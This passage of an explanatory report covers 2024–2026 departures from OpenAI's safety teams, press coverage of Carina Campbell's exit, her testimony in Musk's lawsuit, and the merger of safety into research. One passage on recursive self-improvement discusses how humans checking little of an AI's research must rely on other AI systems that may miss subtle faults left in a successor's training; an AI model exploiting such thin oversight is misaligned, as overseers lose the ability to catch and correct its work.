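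Finally, she urged them to act with "appropriate gravitas", since what they were building was "not just another tech product." This was milder than Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to shiny products. Campbell only warned against a way of thinking that a company could easily adopt after hiring hundreds of people who joined when ChatGPT was already famous.

She had no new job to announce and planned to take a break, write more and talk to people about gaps in AI safety and policy. Several of the questions she listed continued her old work, including the limits of capability tests, what to do about possible AI sentience, and how people could cooperate with AI systems that have something like goals. She also wanted to know whether storytelling could teach the public about AI's risks, and whether AI could help people reason better instead of misleading them.

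### How the press reported it

TweakTown, a technology site, ran the headline *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. It conceded that Campbell "doesn't directly state any problems with OpenAI's AI safety policies", but concluded that the policies clearly fell short of her standards. It based this on her connection with Brundage and her belief that she could do more from outside, neither of which is enough to support that conclusion. Brundage's warning about readiness applied to every frontier lab, and Campbell could work better elsewhere simply because OpenAI had closed the team that did her kind of research.

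Futurism strayed less from her post. It correctly linked her decision to Brundage's exit, but it also wrote that she left because changes at the company had troubled her. She mentions these changes in a separate paragraph, after giving her reason for going, and does not say they contributed, though they may well have. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* kept closer to her words on the cause, naming Brundage's departure and the end of the team. It then placed her in a wave of resignations in which, it said, staff often cited a lack of investment in safety. Campbell did not make that complaint, which was Leike's. None of the three articles included a response from OpenAI.

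Campbell's exit had to do with safety, as the headlines reported. Safety was her field, and she left because she no longer saw a way to do her part of it at OpenAI. Her post describes no unsafe release, skipped test or broken rule, though someone who read only the headlines would probably assume she had discovered something dangerous.

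## What happened to both women and to OpenAI's safety teams by December 2026

After leaving OpenAI, Campbell continued her work on digital minds as managing director of Eleos AI Research. On 7 May 2026 she testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, in federal court in Oakland, California.

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of betraying its charitable mission and using its for-profit arm to enrich themselves. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He also asked the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's 2025 conversion to a for-profit company.

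### Campbell's testimony

Campbell told the jury that during her years at OpenAI the company came to focus less on research and more on commercial products, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She said it had once been a place to talk about AGI safety, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Her team had worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

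She was also concerned about OpenAI's board. Two independent directors resigned after Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, and she thought their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience". She repeated that she had seen no role for herself once OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, and said the company would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

Her testimony helps explain what she wrote in 2024, when she said that certain shifts at OpenAI had unsettled her but did not identify them. She may well have meant the growing focus on products and the changes to the board. Musk's lawyers had called her because her account helped their case, and she was looking back after eighteen months. But she gave the same reason for leaving that she had given her colleagues at the time, before she had any part in the trial.

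The Mendocino Voice wrongly reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was about to close both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May, five months before it closed AGI Readiness. The error makes the closures look like a single decision to abandon long-term safety work, when each followed the departure of the people in charge. In Business Insider's report, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes, Campbell says only that OpenAI eventually eliminated both teams, which is true.

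OpenAI answered the broader charge through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined its board in August 2024. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said about 200 people at the company worked on safety. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that the teams he listed included Safety Systems, Preparedness and an alignment team that helps train models to follow human values.

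Kolter and Campbell could both be right. Most of the groups Kolter listed make or test safeguards for OpenAI's own models, and by his count that work was substantial. Campbell was talking about people who asked whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and a large Safety Systems team doesn't replace them.

### The cross-examination

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The question was central to the company's defence. OpenAI argued that advanced AI needed far more capital than a traditional nonprofit could realistically raise (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Brockman had testified that the founders realised in 2017 that they needed computing power more than any other resource. If so, selling products and taking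 investors' money were ways of pursuing the mission.

Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer makes sense if OpenAI could have served the mission mainly through research and advice, but is harder to defend if OpenAI had to build AGI itself, as its leaders intended. Safety research also uses computing power, and Leike had complained in 2024 that his team struggled to get enough.

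Other parts of her testimony also helped OpenAI. She told the court that she had supported Altman's reinstatement in 2023 because she had understood that his return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". According to Slashdot, she feared that the company might otherwise collapse into Microsoft. Her support was therefore a weak endorsement of Altman, but it shows she thought the board's attempt to remove him had endangered OpenAI more than keeping him would. Some of the 702 employees who signed the letter to the board during that crisis may have reasoned the same way.

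Campbell also said that xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Musk had conceded a week earlier that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and that this was true of xAI too. Their testimony damaged his image as the defender of safe AI, but it had little bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to him.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell, "Do you have any idea how you ended up in this courtroom?" but withdrew the question after Musk's team objected, according to the live blog by Field and Lopatto (2026). Lopatto thought the question was fair. Campbell had not been a director or an executive and had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. Lopatto also wrote that she found it hard to take Campbell seriously because she herself did not believe AGI was possible and saw no use in a team that prepared for it.

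The first objection is much stronger. Campbell could describe how the company's priorities had changed, but she could not tell the jury what anyone had promised Musk. The second objection would apply equally to OpenAI, which had made AGI its mission and told investors, employees and the public that it was coming.

### The dispute over safety reviews

Tasha McCauley, one of the two directors who had resigned, testified by video that Altman had misled people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before its launch. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that, assuming Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Helen Toner, the other director, said that ChatGPT's safety had not been the board's main worry when it fired Altman, and that she was more concerned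 about his leadership and his dealings with investors.

These accusations involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together to review new models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before someone built it into another product.

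The procedure failed at least once, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam, an Indian outlet relaying a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there but later confirmed it. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test unless that advice came from more junior staff.

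On this account, Microsoft was mainly to blame for the test, and the complaint against Altman was that he failed to keep the directors informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, states that he did not tell them about the test in India. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them at a meeting that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one.

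### The verdict

The jury did not have to decide whether any of this amounted to neglect of safety. Early in the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and for unjust enrichment.

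On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline to sue, which was two to three years depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that he had known about its plans for a for-profit arm for much longer than that and sued only when the company became a serious competitor to xAI. Musk replied that nobody had yet broken the trust in 2018 or 2020. He argued that suspecting someone may steal your car is different from the theft itself. He accepted Microsoft's investments of 2019 and 2021 as legitimate and said that the looting came in 2023.

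The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won because the court ruled that the claim against it came too late. Its critics had not proved their case, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. It also neither accepted nor rejected Campbell's account of what had happened to the safety teams.

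### Weng at Thinking Machines Lab and back at OpenAI

The trial coverage does not record Weng taking any public part in this argument about OpenAI's past. After leaving in 2024, she co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The startup later produced Inkling, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By May 2026, 13 of its 42 founding members had left, including three of the six co-founders, while Meta and OpenAI offered researchers very large pay packages.

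Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave when she resigned in late July 2026, writing that the stress and workload had become more than her health could sustain. Within a day or two, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to the company to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* called it ironic that Weng had asked for something "more predictable" and "scoped" and then chose one of the most contested problems in the field. But a problem's importance is a poor guide to how exhausting the job will be. A co-founder has to help with hiring, money and product launches as well as research, and Weng had said she felt guilty about resting while colleagues rushed to finish Inkling. A research post at a large company could well be narrower than that.

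Her return also fits a wider pattern. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group of researchers who move constantly between the leading laboratories, drawn by money, computing power, and influence over what gets built. Some of them worry that AI will soon automate part of their work and reduce their bargaining power. Weng has not said that any of this influenced her. Still, the pattern makes it risky to treat either her exit or her return as a judgment on OpenAI's safety record.

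Weng's new job is in recursive self-improvement, which is meant to make future models more capable, whereas her old team, Safety Systems, made OpenAI's models safer to release. Recursive self-improvement is also close to a danger that OpenAI identified while she was there. Under the company's 2023 Preparedness Framework, a model that could do AI research entirely by itself would have scored critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the score.

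Weng had used AI to improve AI before, on a much smaller scale. Her team's moderation classifier helped choose its own training examples. Her work on rule-based rewards used one language model to grade another's answers, though even the best grader sometimes misjudged them.

Those were fairly simple judgements, such as whether a reply contained an apology, and a person could check one in seconds. It would take much longer to check whether an AI system had designed a sound experiment or left a subtle fault in its successor's training. If people check only a small share of such work, they have to rely on other AI systems for the rest, and those systems may make the same mistakes.

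### Safety Systems under Heidecke and Glaese

OpenAI reorganised Weng's old department in the month she came back. Johannes Heidecke, her co-author on rule-based rewards, had run it since she left. He had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his work as head covered safeguards, model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese as part of a merger of safety and research. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a replacement. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relays Wired's reporting on the memo, calls Glaese's position, Vice President of Research and Safety, "a newly created role". But Weng had held the same title from August 2024, so what changed in 2026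 was who the safety teams reported to.

Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains the reasoning. A team that sees a model only at the end of development can find problems, but only after its colleagues have made many of the decisions that caused them. Safety researchers who work beside the developers might catch the same problems while they are still easy to fix.

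The objection is that a separate safety team can push back against developers, whose job is to make models more capable and release them. If both groups answer to the same research leader, that leader may settle a disagreement before anyone outside the department hears of it. Critics cited by The Next Web thought a merged team would have less power to delay or block a product.

The launch of GPT-4o in 2024, when staff reportedly had only nine days for safety tests, supports both sides. If safety researchers had worked on the model from the start, they might have needed less time at the end. But a team with real independence could have insisted on more than nine days, and OpenAI's separate teams evidently did not get more time.

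The merger made the safety teams somewhat less independent of the people they were checking, but those teams had never had the final say. Preparedness could only advise even when it was a separate team.

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model not yet released at the time, gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. It moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on who could use the model's strongest capabilities. This shows that OpenAI was still willing to take precautions that slowed its work, but not who asked for them or what would have happened if the research leadership had disagreed.

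### Other departures in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team, the 16-month-old Mission Alignment, which had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist".

In May Achiam testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial. He said that at a staff meeting in 2018 he had called Musk's plan to race towards AGI unsafe, and Musk had called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave him a golden trophy of a donkey's hindquarters, engraved with a message telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety. The judge did not want the trophy in evidence, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese article on his departure. Achiam also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, which gave him a reason to want the company to win. He had left OpenAI by early July, less than two months after testifying.

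Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, less than a year after she joined. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Tom's Guide grouped her exit with Heidecke's and Achiam's, but cautioned that it would be unfair to assume they left over a shared disagreement without evidence linking their decisions.
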